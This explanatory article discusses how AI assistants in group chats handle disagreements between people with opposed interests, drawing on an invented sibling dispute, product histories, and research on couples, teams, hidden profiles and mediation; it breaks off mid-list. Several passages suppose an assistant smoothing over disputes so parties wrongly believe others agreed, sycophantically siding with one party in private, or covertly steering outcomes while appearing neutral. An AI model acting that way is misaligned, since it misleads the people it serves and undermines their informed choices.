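# Conflict avoidance by AI assistants in conversations between people with opposed interests

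## An assistant in a conversation between people who disagree

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Most people talk to one alone, but several companies have also put assistants into group conversations, such as family chats, work channels and meetings, and some couples bring one into their arguments. The people in these conversations often want different things, and an assistant trained to be agreeable can easily fall into writing as though they all agreed. Conflict avoidance means this habit and the related one of not mentioning a disagreement.

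Avoiding conflict isn't always a fault. Families and teams get along partly by leaving things unsaid, and few people want an assistant that points out every difference in taste when they book a restaurant. Avoidance does harm when someone wrongly believes the others have agreed and acts on that belief.

### Three siblings and a house

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla share a chat with an assistant about their mother's house. Their mother owns it and still lives there, but she can no longer manage her affairs, so her children have to decide together what happens to it. Ana lives with her as her carer and wants to keep the house. Ben wants to sell it now, and Carla wants to sell it later to pay for a care home. They disagree on four points.

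| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to sell | No | Yes | Yes |
| When | Not in their mother's lifetime, if ever | Now | When their mother needs a care home |
| Whether Ana is paid for her care work | Yes | No, because she lives there rent-free | Yes, but only out of the sale |
| How much their mother's wish to stay counts | It should decide the matter | Little, because she can't judge the costs any more | Something, but less than good care |

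A party is a person in the conversation who has a stake in the outcome. Ana, Ben and Carla are parties. Their mother has more at stake than any of them, but she is not a party because she isn't in the chat. An assistant could be fair to all three siblings and still overlook her interests.

The siblings have opposed interests, meaning that one party's gain is at least partly another's loss. Whatever Ana receives for her care work comes out of money that the three would otherwise share. Their interests are only partly opposed, though, because all three also want their mother looked after, which can benefit them all.

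Negotiators distinguish between a party's position, which is what it demands, and its interest, which is the need or aim behind the demand. Ben's position is that the house should go on the market now. He has told the assistant privately that he is in debt, so his interest is probably in having cash soon. A quick sale would give him that, but a loan from his sisters against his share might too, and it would let Ana stay where she is. Only Ben and the assistant know about the debt that suggests this solution, and Ben disclosed it in confidence.

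### Facts, interests and values

What the assistant can usefully do depends on what the siblings are disagreeing about.

Some disagreements are about facts, and evidence can settle them. If Ben says local care homes charge half of what they actually do, the assistant can look up the fees and correct him, even though this helps Carla's case. Replying that "there are different views on the cost" would be false balance, which means treating two claims as equally sound when the evidence favours one.

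Other disagreements are about interests. Ben and Carla could accept the same valuation and fee schedule and still want the money at different times. They can't work out who should give way by doing more research. The assistant can ask what each of them needs the money for and look for an arrangement that serves more than one need, which is much of what human mediators do.

Disagreements about values concern what ought to count in the first place. How much weight their mother's wish deserves is one of these. The assistant can't look up the answer, and splitting the difference makes little sense when the question is whether she stays in her home. It can state each view in words that its holder would accept, and make clear that the siblings still have to choose. (If the law where they live obliges them to take her wish into account, that much is a fact, and the assistant should tell them.)

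Most real quarrels mix questions of fact, interest and value. In the dispute over Ana's pay, the factual questions are how many hours she works and what a hired carer would cost. Interests are involved because the money comes from a common pot, and the question of value is whether a daughter should take money for looking after her mother. An assistant that answers with the local hourly rate addresses only the facts. It also unintentionally favours Ana, because quoting a rate suggests that some payment is due.

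People easily mistake one sort of disagreement for another, and the mistake is hard to notice afterwards. Volpe's *The couples using ChatGPT as their therapist* describes a film producer, Nick Sadler, who thought of the weekend as free of plans. When his wife put a short hangout on their calendar, he thought she had failed to consider his schedule. He opened a group chat in ChatGPT and told it to act as a neutral mediator. ChatGPT replied that both had behaved logically given what each understood, and that "this is not primarily a respect problem. It's a classification problem." It suggested that in future they ask each other whether a plan was only an idea or a firm booking.

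Sadler complained about a lack of consideration, and ChatGPT treated the complaint as a misunderstanding about what a calendar entry meant. That may well have been right. But if Sadler was annoyed about something larger, the same reply would have sounded just as sensible while drawing attention away from the larger problem.

### Silence, smoothing over, surfacing and inflaming

Suppose Ben writes in the siblings' chat that they might as well have the house valued this month. Carla agrees. Ana writes "fine". Ben then asks the assistant to summarize where things stand. The assistant can handle the disagreement in four ways.

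The assistant can openly decline to summarize the conversation by saying, "I'll leave the summing-up to the three of you. Shall I find some valuers?" This leaves the siblings without a summary but misleads nobody. Posting a list of valuers without saying that it won't summarize is riskier, because Ana's "fine" may then pass for consent to a sale.

Smoothing over means hiding, blurring or playing down a real disagreement to keep the conversation pleasant. Here the assistant might say, "You all want what's best for your mother, and you're making good progress. A valuation is a great next step!" Each of those statements is defensible, but together they could lead Carla to believe that Ana has agreed to sell.

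Surfacing the disagreement means stating it so that every party can see what it is about: "You've agreed to a valuation but not to a sale. Ana wants to keep the house, Ben wants to sell now, and Carla wants to sell later to pay for a care home. You also disagree about paying Ana for her care and about how much your mother's wish should count." This covers all four points without guessing at anyone's motives or mentioning Ben's debt.

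An assistant inflames a disagreement when it raises hostility by more than the content of the disagreement requires. For example, it might reply, "Ben wants his money now, whatever that does to your mother, and Ana is living rent-free and calling it care." This reply is ruder than the previous one and less informative, since it leaves out Carla. Its first half comes close to revealing what Ben said in private.

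The words "more than the content requires" matter because the surfacing reply may upset Ana too. She reads in plain words that her brother and sister both want to sell the house she lives in, and that hurt comes from the disagreement itself. Finding out whether a wording adds to the upset requires comparing it with another wording of the same content.

An assistant can also smooth over a dispute in one conversation and inflame it in another. It might tell the three siblings together that they nearly agree, and tell Ben in private that his sisters are being unreasonable. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, could plausibly produce both replies. The assistant can please all three siblings at once only by being vague, but it can please Ben in private by taking his side.

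Futurism's *Poison Tongue* describes a marriage in which only one spouse consulted ChatGPT. The husband said that arguments the couple had resolved years earlier came back ferociously over a single summer. He also said that when their ten-year-old sent a message out of concern for his parents, the wife immediately asked ChatGPT to respond to it. The couple are now divorcing. This is the husband's account, and the marriage had nearly ended in 2023, so the case can't establish that the chatbot caused the breakup. It does show a situation in which one spouse couldn't see or correct what the other was telling the assistant.

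Mediators and facilitators are models for a better approach. A mediator is a third party who helps disputants reach their own settlement and cannot impose one. A facilitator runs a group's discussion, whether or not there is a dispute. Neither decides who is right, but companies have sometimes offered assistants in a role that does. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) suggested using the feature for "settling a friendly debate with an impartial referee". An assistant can reasonably referee a question about care-home fees, but its ruling on how much weight to give a mother's wish would only add a fourth opinion.

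### Where people have used such assistants

Many people who bring an assistant into a private quarrel use an ordinary chatbot. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), a reporter in a spat with her new boyfriend decided they could use a mediator and turned to ChatGPT. An assistant used this way can become a go-between. If each partner reads only what it passes on, neither can check the assistant's version against what the other wrote.

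On 13 November 2025, OpenAI opened group chats in ChatGPT to users in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later, it began extending them worldwide to all logged-in users on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. A member could invite up to 20 people by link. OpenAI had taught ChatGPT to follow the conversation and decide from context when to respond and when to stay quiet, and anyone could ask for a reply by mentioning it by name. OpenAI published no figures with the launch on how well ChatGPT judged when to respond, whether or not people were disagreeing.

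In ChatGPT's group chats, the model behind each answer depended partly on the subscription of the person ChatGPT was answering, so if Ben paid and Ana didn't, his questions could go to a better model than hers. OpenAI also kept personal memory, the notes that ChatGPT stores about a user from earlier private chats, out of group chats. If Ben had mentioned a debt in a private chat, ChatGPT could neither have leaked it in the siblings' chat nor used it to find a settlement. The invented assistant has a harder problem because it has both the private message and the shared chat.

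One argument for sharing an assistant is that people who consult one separately may come back with conflicting answers. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* quoted David Petrou, the founder of Continua, whose bot joins existing group texts. He described friends who each consult ChatGPT and then report back to one another, which he likened to "dueling ChatGPT responses". This could do more harm in a dispute, since each party may arrive with an answer based on their own account of events. But Axios also noted that most users still preferred to talk to AI one-on-one, and that bots in groups tend to interrupt or help too much.

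OpenAI's experiment with group chats was short. According to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to start or join a group chat since 9 July 2026. Existing chats are read-only in the UK, while members elsewhere can keep writing in them as long as messaging stays enabled. OpenAI said it retired the feature to simplify the product and that it still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative.

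Microsoft followed a similar course with Copilot. In October 2025 it launched a shared chat for up to 32 people, in which the assistant would summarise threads, propose options and tally votes (Microsoft, 2025). (A tally in the siblings' chat would come out two to one for selling, but it would hide Ben and Carla's disagreement about when to sell, and their mother would have no vote.) *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps* (Bishop, 2026) reported the end of the feature, and Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* gives 18 August 2026 as the start of a gradual withdrawal.

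For home use, that leaves mainly Meta's assistant, which people call into a chat by typing @Meta AI. Hilotin's *WhatsApp* lists settling friendly arguments among the assistant's uses on Messenger. Whether it still works in WhatsApp groups is less clear. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) found users complaining in September that tagging had stopped working in their groups, though WhatsApp's help pages still listed the feature and Meta had confirmed nothing. A privacy setting that blocks the assistant in a particular chat could explain some of the complaints. In a WhatsApp group, Meta AI can read only what someone explicitly shares with it, not the message history. If Ben tagged it in the siblings' group, it would have only his account of the dispute.

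Companies are still building assistants for group conversations at work. On 23 June, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced a version of its Claude assistant for Slack, the workplace chat service, in beta for business customers. One Claude serves everybody in a channel and remembers what is said there. If the customer switches on "ambient" behaviour, it also speaks up unasked, for instance to follow up an unresolved thread that has gone quiet. Cat Wu, head of product for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork tools, told Fortune (2026) that those tools and ordinary chat are "very single-player", whereas Claude Tag is "multiplayer". Members can also message Claude privately, as Ben did. Administrators can read a log of everything Claude has done and who requested it, which an employee might want to know before asking for help in a dispute with her manager.

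Microsoft offers Copilot as a member of group chats in Teams, its workplace chat and meeting service. The feature was still in public preview in July 2026. Copilot answers from the files and messages of whoever asks the question. Microsoft says that when an answer draws on material that others in the chat can't open, the asker sees the answer first and can approve or reject sharing it. If the asker rejects it, the content stays private, but everyone else receives a notice that a response could not be shared.

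Teams meetings have a separate assistant, Facilitator, which takes shared notes, checks for an agenda and, according to Microsoft, summarises "key decisions and open questions". In a notice updated on 12 November, Microsoft (2026) scheduled a feature for February 2027 that will let Facilitator detect gaps in what participants know and fill them by searching the web. That should help with disagreements about facts. But Facilitator has to record a dispute over interests or values as either a decision or an open question. If the siblings held their discussion in Teams, it could easily record the valuation that Ana called "fine" as a decision.

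## What airing or avoiding a disagreement does to the people in it

When Ana writes "fine" in the siblings' chat, she may be agreeing to the valuation, giving way to her brother or putting off a quarrel. Psychologists have studied the effects of such responses in couples, work teams and committees for decades. None of the studies below involved an AI, but they give some idea of how an assistant affects people when it raises a disagreement or keeps it hidden.

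### What counts as avoiding

The best-known scheme for classifying how people behave in a conflict comes from a questionnaire that Kenneth Thomas and Ralph Kilmann published in 1974. It uses two scales. Assertiveness is how hard a person pursues her own concerns, and cooperativeness is how far she tries to meet the other person's. The two scales give five modes. Competing is assertive and uncooperative, and accommodating is the reverse. Collaborating is high on both scales, because the person looks for an arrangement that serves everyone fully. Compromising is in the middle. A person who is avoiding pursues neither her own concerns nor the other person's, and changes the subject, postpones the talk or walks away.

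Avoiding a dispute is easy to confuse with accommodating the other person. Ben and Carla can't tell from Ana's "fine" whether she'll accept a sale for her brother's sake or can't face the subject today. In the first case she is accommodating him and the dispute is over, but in the second she is avoiding the subject and nothing has changed.

The category also covers both someone who wants an evening to calm down and someone who never mentions a problem in twenty years of marriage, and a questionnaire score for avoiding doesn't distinguish between them. It also describes how a person handles her own dispute, whereas an assistant that smooths things over makes that choice for all three siblings, including any who would rather argue it out.

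### Couples

In *What Type of Communication during Conflict is Beneficial for Intimate Relationships?*, Overall and McNulty (2017) argue that whether couples should be nice to each other, as much popular advice recommends, depends on the problem. They distinguish two things that people often conflate: whether a remark expresses opposition or cooperation, and whether it is direct or indirect. Suppose a husband keeps lending money to his brother. His wife opposes him directly if she says "You have to stop this," and indirectly if she sulks until he asks what's wrong. Proposing a monthly limit is direct cooperation, while hugging him and changing the subject is indirect cooperation.

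On their account, direct opposition helps when the problem is serious and the partner can change. It can do harm when the partner lacks the confidence or security to respond well. Affection and validation can harm a couple who need to deal with a serious problem, but may help when the problem is minor, when nobody can change it, or when the partner gets so defensive that discussion achieves nothing.

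If the loans in the example are emptying the couple's savings, a wife who responds only with affection gives her husband no reason to stop. A blunt complaint would spoil the evening but show him how much the matter means to her. A complaint about his chronic illness would spoil the evening too, but it could not lead to any change. The more serious the problem, the more the couple stands to gain from a change, but talking can bring one about only if the problem is something he can change.

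Nickola Overall and her team watch couples discuss their problems in the laboratory and then follow them over time. She told the NZ Herald that the team sees yelling, swearing and crying as well as warmth and affection. Satisfaction tends to decline slightly over the years, but couples who bring their problems into the open have stronger relationships over time. This is a correlation, even though the researchers saw the conversations before the outcomes. They didn't assign couples to speak up or keep quiet, and couples who already trust each other may find it easier to complain.

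Keith Sanford, a psychologist at Baylor University, also doubts that one rule works for everybody. He found that satisfied couples with a big disagreement were likely to reach a big resolution however negative they had been while discussing it. According to Medical News Today, he concluded that "neither theory is quite right", referring to some researchers' view that couples should refrain from negative communication in a conflict and others' view that it is a natural part of resolving one.

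There is less direct evidence on the effects of avoiding a disagreement. In *Successful negotiation of goal conflict between romantic partners predicts better goal outcomes*, a study from the Covid-19 pandemic, a few participants said that they or their partners avoided discussing clashes between their goals, and they often judged this unsuccessful. A month later, most participants said they were trying to communicate clearly and respectfully, and none had noticed an increase in conflict. These accounts come from a handful of people describing their own relationships, so they are more useful as illustration than as evidence.

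### Teams at work

Researchers who study work teams have mostly looked at how much conflict a team has, and of what kind. Task conflict is disagreement about the work, such as its goals or how to carry it out. Relationship conflict is friction between the people doing it. Researchers usually measure both by questionnaire, asking members, for instance, how often they disagree about the work or how much anger there is in the group.

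In *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, De Dreu and Weingart (2003) count disputes over facts and the distribution of resources as task conflict, and disputes over values as relationship conflict. By this definition, the siblings have a task conflict about when to sell the house and a relationship conflict about how much their mother's wish should count. The labels can mislead here, because the weight given to her wish is as much a part of the decision as the timing of the sale.

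In the 1990s many researchers came to believe that task conflict was good for teams because it made them examine their ideas, and management textbooks repeated this. De Dreu and Weingart tested the belief with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. They used 30 studies, none of them published before 1994. The correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.23, almost the same as for relationship conflict. (Correlations run from −1 to 1. One of −0.23 means that teams with more conflict tended to do somewhat worse, and it accounts for about 5% of the differences in performance between teams.)

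Nine years later, *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) pooled 116 studies of 8,880 groups and found almost no correlation between task conflict and performance. The latest meta-analysis, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun), covers 268 samples, and its estimate falls between the two earlier ones.

| Correlation | De Dreu and Weingart | de Wit and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
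|---|---|---|---|
| Task conflict and performance | −0.23 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Relationship conflict and performance | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Task conflict and members' satisfaction | −0.32 | −0.24 | Not studied |
| Relationship conflict and members' satisfaction | −0.54 | −0.54 | Not studied |

The first two meta-analyses disagree about task conflict mainly because they pooled different studies. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013), the thesis in which the 2012 study also appears, reports that de Wit and his co-authors reran their analysis on only the studies available to De Dreu and Weingart. They got the same general pattern as De Dreu and Weingart had, so the disagreement came from the newer studies. Among other things, these raised the number of studies on decision-making teams from five to 23.

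The correlation also varies widely around its average of −0.01. De Wit and colleagues estimated that the true correlation lies between −0.38 and 0.36 in 90% of settings. It was −0.21 in teams lower down an organisation and 0.09 in top management teams, though 0.09 is too close to zero to establish a benefit. The correlation was also higher where researchers had measured decision quality or financial results, and lower where task conflict went together with relationship conflict. Yuan and colleagues confirmed the finding about relationship conflict.

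Yuan and colleagues also found that studies gave more favourable results for task conflict when their questionnaires asked about debates and discussions than when they asked about conflict and disagreement in general. Part of the apparent damage may therefore come from disagreements that members experienced as fights. The results were also worse when team members rated their own performance, perhaps because people who have been quarrelling take a gloomier view of their work.

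All these figures are correlational. De Dreu and Weingart point out that poor performance could cause conflict, since a failing team has reason to rethink its plans and its members may start blaming one another. The figures are also hard to use in deciding whether to speak up, because a team whose members keep their objections to themselves may report very little conflict. The amount of conflict therefore doesn't show whether people aired their disagreements or avoided them.

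In *Moving Beyond Relationship and Task Conflict*, DeChurch, Mesmer-Magnus and Doty (2013) pooled 45 studies covering 3,218 teams to examine how teams handled their conflicts. Team performance correlated positively with open discussion (0.33) and collaborating (0.31), and negatively with avoiding (−0.17) and competing (−0.23). The amount of task and relationship conflict explained only 3% of the differences in performance, while how much the teams collaborated, avoided and competed explained another 13%.

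The figure for avoiding rests on only eight correlations, and in some settings the connection may be absent or even slightly positive. DeChurch and colleagues suggest that a team that leaves a personal quarrel alone may have more time for its work. The results are also correlational, and a team that is doing well may find openness easier. Still, competing did no better than avoiding, which counts against the idea that airing a disagreement is always better than not airing it. Airing disagreements can leave a team worse off if its members are only trying to win.

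### When each person knows something different

Groups can also make bad decisions when nobody is hiding a disagreement, because they agree too soon. Psychologists study this with the hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best choice only by pooling what each of them alone knows.

Suppose the siblings have agreed that their mother should move to a care home and have to choose between two, Elm and Oak. For simplicity, assume every reason carries the same weight.

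| Who knows it | Reasons for Elm | Reasons for Oak |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Lower fees; closer to the family | None |
| Only Ana | None | Has a nurse on duty at night |
| Only Ben | None | Has a room free now |
| Only Carla | None | Lets residents keep a dog |

Ana knows two reasons for Elm and one for Oak, so she prefers Elm. Her siblings Ben and Carla know the same two reasons for Elm, and each knows a different reason for Oak, so they prefer Elm too. They would vote unanimously for Elm unless they first shared everything they know, in which case Oak would win by three reasons to two.

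*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) traces the hidden profile task to a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus. In that experiment, 83% of groups found the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the information was scattered among them. Groups tend to compare preferences instead of information. They also talk more about what everyone already knows, partly because more people can mention it, and members tend to bring up facts that support the option they already like.

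Stasser and Titus had expected groups with divided opinions to do better, but those groups did not. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspected that the test was poor, so they designed another. They asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. On the full information, Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and six bad. But each student received only a selection of this information, in which C had three good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and two bad. All three rivals therefore looked better than C, so the members of a group could each prefer a different candidate and all be wrong.

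| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Surprisingly, the second row shows that disagreement helped even when nobody in the group was right. Groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for unanimous groups, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. Members of one unanimous group mentioned no information at all. They just told one another whom they preferred and chose him. A lone dissenter facing two people who agreed helped as much as a three-way split.

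This is stronger evidence than the team surveys because the experimenters put the groups together themselves, but it has weaknesses. If dissent made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one between the first two rows about four times in a hundred. The experimenters also couldn't choose which students would favour C on incomplete information, so the groups in the third row may have contained unusually perceptive students. Nearly three-quarters of the groups that disagreed without a supporter of C still got it wrong.

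The basic failure to pool information is much better established. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information. Groups decided better when they spent a larger share of the discussion on information that only one member had known beforehand.

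It's harder to apply these results to people with opposed interests. The students all wanted the same thing, a correct answer and a chance to win a music voucher, and the experimenters had told them that a correct answer existed. Toma and Butera, in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, note that members of real groups often have competitive incentives. Ben hasn't forgotten to mention his debt. He is keeping it back, and a longer discussion won't necessarily bring it out. Nor could any amount of pooled information show the siblings how much weight their mother's wish deserves. What carries over is that people who think they agree stop talking sooner. An assistant that wrongly tells the siblings they are nearly there may cut off the conversation in which one of them would have mentioned the night nurse. (Supporting a lone dissenter takes further measures, since he may pay for speaking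 up.)

### When avoiding is the better course

Avoiding a disagreement makes sense when the issue is trivial, which fits Overall and McNulty's conclusion about minor problems. Arguing out every difference over the dishwasher would take up too much of a couple's time. A small irritation that comes back every week is a harder case, because the partner who keeps quiet about it may be avoiding a problem that is no longer small.

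Leaving a subject alone is also sensible when tempers are too high. De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment by Carnevale and Probst in which people who expected a hostile negotiation became less flexible in their thinking and less creative, while those who expected a cooperative one became more so. A party who is shouting is unlikely to notice that a loan might suit everyone better than a sale. But this is a reason for waiting, and the waiting should have an end. If Ana says she'll talk about the house on Sunday, her brother and sister know that the matter is still open. Her "fine" doesn't tell them that. (Mediators have their own ways of lowering the temperature without dropping the subject.)

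Some disagreements have no possible remedy. Two siblings may remember their childhood differently and never settle which of them their mother preferred. De Dreu and Weingart go further and conclude from earlier research that relationship conflict in general is "best avoided". That is reasonable advice for colleagues who dislike each other's manners but can still work together. It fits the siblings badly, because they can't decide what happens to the house without taking some view on their disagreement about values.

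People can also be wrong about whether a remedy exists. Ana may keep quiet because she thinks a quick sale is inevitable. She doesn't know about Ben's debt, so she can't know that lending him money might let her stay. Her silence is sensible given what she knows, but it's a mistake once you include what Ben knows, much like the unanimous vote for Elm.

In the last case, disagreeing is dangerous for one of the parties. Someone whose partner is violent may have learned which subjects to avoid, and her silence may be what keeps her safe. Research on couples is a poor guide here because nobody storms out in Overall's laboratory, and the researchers never see the physical aggression that they know some of the couples experience at home. The finding that openness strengthens relationships therefore can't show that openness is safe for someone who goes home with a violent partner. The danger can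 also be economic, since an employee who contradicts her manager in a shared channel may lose her job. An assistant that sees only the messages has little chance of telling this kind of silence from Ana's, and if it raises the disagreement in front of everyone, the person in danger bears the consequences.

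## What human mediators do with a disagreement

People in a quarrel usually disagree and fight at the same time. Mediators want them to state what they disagree about, and most work hard to keep them from fighting while they do it. An AI assistant that avoids conflict also prevents fighting, but it does so by leaving out the disagreement.

### The stages of a mediation

If Ana, Ben and Carla took their dispute over the house to a mediator, they would probably go through six stages, though programmes differ and mediators often go back a step.

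The mediator opens by explaining that she won't decide the dispute, setting rules such as not interrupting, and asking everyone to sign an agreement to mediate. The rules limit the argument before it starts, but by signing, the siblings also admit that they have a dispute, which they never did in their chat. That admission would make it hard for Ben to mistake Ana's "fine" for consent.

Each of them then gives an account while the others listen, and most of the disagreement comes out here. If Ana says only that she'll go along with the others, the mediator can ask where she would live. Having a turn also helps Carla, because a quarrel between Ana and Ben about whether to sell could easily drown out her view on when to do it.

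The mediator draws up a list of issues from these accounts. She records Ben's complaint that Ana is living off their mother as "payment for care work", which drops the insult and keeps the disagreement. The list also affects which disagreements the siblings discuss. If the mediator writes "when to sell", she has sided with Ben and Carla, since Ana disputes that they should sell at all. If she leaves out their mother's wish to stay, the siblings may never come back to it.

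The mediator next asks about the interests behind each position. Ben may not want to mention his debt in front of his sisters, so she can offer him a caucus, a private meeting between a mediator and one party. He can tell her about the debt there, and she can't tell Ana and Carla unless he agrees. Private messages to an AI assistant create a similar problem. Even in the joint session, the siblings wouldn't be entirely free to put things their own way. Garcia (1995) found in *The Problematics of Representation in Community Mediation Hearings* that mediators limit and shape how parties express themselves, although many community mediation programmes aim to let people speak for themselves.

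When the siblings turn to options, the mediator may ask them to collect ideas before judging any. That way, somebody can suggest a loan to Ben without starting a fight over it. Many of the ideas come from mediators. In the 15 small claims hearings analysed in *Negotiating Negotiation* (Garcia, 2000), mediators made proposals and asked the parties where they stood. According to *Interactional Constraints on Proposal Generation in Mediation Hearings*, a mediator can suggest a solution without committing herself to it. A party has less freedom, because if Carla mentions selling in two years, Ben will probably treat that as her opening offer.

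The last stage is agreement or impasse. Writing down an agreement exposes disagreements that vague wording hid. All three siblings could accept "we'll sell when the time is right", but they would discover how little they had agreed on when the mediator asked who decides when that is. If they reach an impasse, she can still list what they have and haven't settled. That list is more useful than a vague agreement, because none of them will act in the mistaken belief that the others consented.

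### Facilitative, evaluative and transformative mediation

Mediators from different schools vary in how much of a disagreement they bring out and what they do with it. A facilitative mediator manages the discussion and keeps her opinion of the dispute to herself. An evaluative mediator assesses the strength of each side's case and may predict what a court would do. A transformative mediator cares less about reaching a settlement than about helping the parties speak up for themselves and understand each other.

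They would react differently if Ben said that Ana already lives rent-free and shouldn't get paid as well. The facilitative mediator might ask him what arrangement he would consider fair, and then ask Ana the same. This brings out the disagreement while directing the siblings towards a solution. The evaluative mediator might tell them how a judge would probably treat a claim for past care work. This would bring out the legal side of the disagreement and might settle it, but the siblings could then drop the question of whether a daughter should take money for such work before they had properly discussed it.

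The transformative mediator might say to Ana's brother, "You feel she's already had her share," and let Ana answer him directly, even in anger. Of the three mediators, she does the least to contain the argument, because she regards the anger as part of what Ana has to say. The risk is that the siblings go home understanding each other better but still without a plan for the house.

### How turn-taking prevents arguments

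Arguments in ordinary conversation tend to continue once they start. When someone accuses you of something, you normally deny it at once, since silence looks like an admission. The accuser must then back down or repeat the charge, which calls for another denial. In *Dispute Resolution Without Disputing*, Garcia (1991) examined how mediation interrupts this exchange. She videotaped all nine initial hearings that a Californian county programme held over six months in 1987. The disputes were between neighbours, relatives, landlords and tenants, and customers and businesses.

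The mediators, who were volunteers with five days' training, asked the complainant for her story first, then the respondent for his. Neither was supposed to interrupt the other. Both addressed the mediators, so they mostly spoke of each other as "he" or "she". The two disputants sat on the same side of a long table and had to turn their heads to make eye contact. When two neighbours began arguing directly about a parking space, one mediator tried to change the subject, and the other then told them she didn't want any "cross talk".

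One of these neighbours had found paint, rubbish and powdered milk in her car, and she told the mediators that only the other woman could be responsible. The accused woman shook her head but didn't reply until more than half an hour later, when it was her turn to speak. By then her denial was part of her own story rather than a retort, so it didn't call for an immediate answer.

Garcia counted 321 accusations in the nine hearings. Only 25 (8%) addressed the other party as "you". In 121 (38%), the speaker didn't name a culprit, as when a customer complained of work that "wasn't completed" without mentioning the mechanic. The parties toned down 60% of their accusations, either by not naming a culprit or in other ways, such as saying "I think" or "maybe".

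The delay also lets a party leave an accusation unanswered without seeming to admit it. The woman with the damaged car had also complained of verbal abuse in the garden, banging noises and a motorcycle that ruined the grass. Nobody mentioned these complaints again. Garcia considers this helpful because fewer issues are easier to settle. But the delay limits how much the parties express their disagreement, as well as how much they argue. A mediator who doesn't ask about the complaints can't tell whether the woman has dropped them or believes that her neighbour has conceded them.

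The mediators' remarks sometimes smoothed over a disagreement and sometimes brought it into the open. When a divorced father listed the weekends he had given up to his ex-wife, his mediator said, "It sounds like your flexibility is working?" He replied that it was "infringing upon my time!" The mediator had turned his complaint into a compliment. In a landlord's case, the mediator asked the tenant outright whether she was unable to pay the monthly rent of $1,165, and she said that she was, for now. The exchange made the problem clear to everyone without accusing anyone.

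Garcia compared the hearings with other researchers' work on ordinary arguments, not with a group of similar disputants who had no mediator. The mediators also urged compromise at the start, so the turn-taking may not be the only reason for the mild language. Not all mediators control turns so tightly. Garcia (2019) notes in *Minimizing and Managing Argumentative Talk in Mediation* that British divorce mediators let couples speak to each other at length, even when they argued. A group chat is closer to ordinary conversation than to Garcia's hearings. An assistant can ask each sibling for an account in turn, but it can't stop Ben from replying before Ana has finished.

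### Steering while appearing neutral

A mediator who controls the discussion can influence how it ends. Greatbatch and Dingwall (1989), in *Selective Facilitation*, analysed about thirteen minutes of a British divorce mediation that resembles the siblings' dispute. Paul and Hazel had two children under five and owned the family home and a second house that they rented out. They had already agreed on custody, visits and child support. Paul, who was staying with his sister, wanted to sell both houses so that he and Hazel could each buy somewhere else. Hazel wanted to stay in the family home with the children.

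Without ever stating a preference, the mediator kept returning to the idea that Paul should take the rented house and Hazel keep the family home, and she didn't help the couple explore a sale. She proposed that they start the child support payments and leave the houses for later. Paul objected that he couldn't afford the payments while Hazel was still running the house, and that her money troubles would affect the children too. The mediator replied, "you're not proposing to take their home away," which Paul could hardly contradict.

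She then asked Hazel, but not Paul, whether she would try the plan, and offered to write a summary for the couple and their solicitors. When Paul protested that he had nowhere of his own to live, she suggested the rented house again and began to close the session. At the end, Paul said he had sometimes felt that a solicitor would handle things better, whereas Hazel would have liked more meetings.

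Greatbatch and Dingwall call this selective facilitation, meaning that the mediator gives the parties chances to talk through one outcome and not another. It differs from ordinary chairing, such as keeping people to the topic, because it pushes towards a result. Each remark could pass for neutral on its own, and if challenged, the mediator could have said that she was only summarising Paul's view or mentioning a possibility. The steering is visible only over the whole conversation, in what she followed up and what she let drop.

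They argue that pressure becomes a problem when nobody can see it. Paul couldn't argue against a preference that the mediator had never stated. They don't accuse her of acting unethically or claim that exploring a sale would have changed the outcome. Hazel was the party whom mediators would normally regard as weaker, and the children may have been better off staying in their home.

The researchers chose this extract to illustrate a pattern. They report that the pattern recurred in their recordings of 45 sessions, but they don't give a count, and the sessions covered only 15 cases and three mediators. The extract shows that a mediator can steer people while looking neutral, but not how common this is.

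Mediators can contain much more serious matters in similar ways. *The Marginalization of Domestic Violence in Divorce Mediation* (Greatbatch and Dingwall, 1999) examined how mediators handled allegations of violence, and the title indicates that they tended to marginalize them.

An AI assistant could do to Ben what this mediator did to Paul. It might ask a helpful question whenever someone mentioned a loan, ask none when Ben mentioned a sale, and then post a summary that hardly mentioned the sale. Anyone checking its messages one by one would find nothing partisan.

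### What happened to the parties afterwards

Garcia's recordings and those of Greatbatch and Dingwall end with the session. Two 2016 studies for the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts also followed the parties afterwards. Lorig Charkoudian, then executive director of Community Mediation Maryland, designed both and analysed the data. *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* covers 269 participants in 116 cases mediated on the day of trial, mostly small claims and landlord-tenant disputes. *What Works in Child Access Mediation* covers 270 participants in 135 custody cases.

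Trained observers sat in on the sessions and classified what the mediators did. The researchers questioned the participants before and after the session, telephoned them again after an average of about four months in the small claims study and seven in the custody study, and checked court records a year on. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which behaviours tend to occur together, and arrived at these groups:

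- Reflecting means saying back the feelings and interests that a party has expressed.
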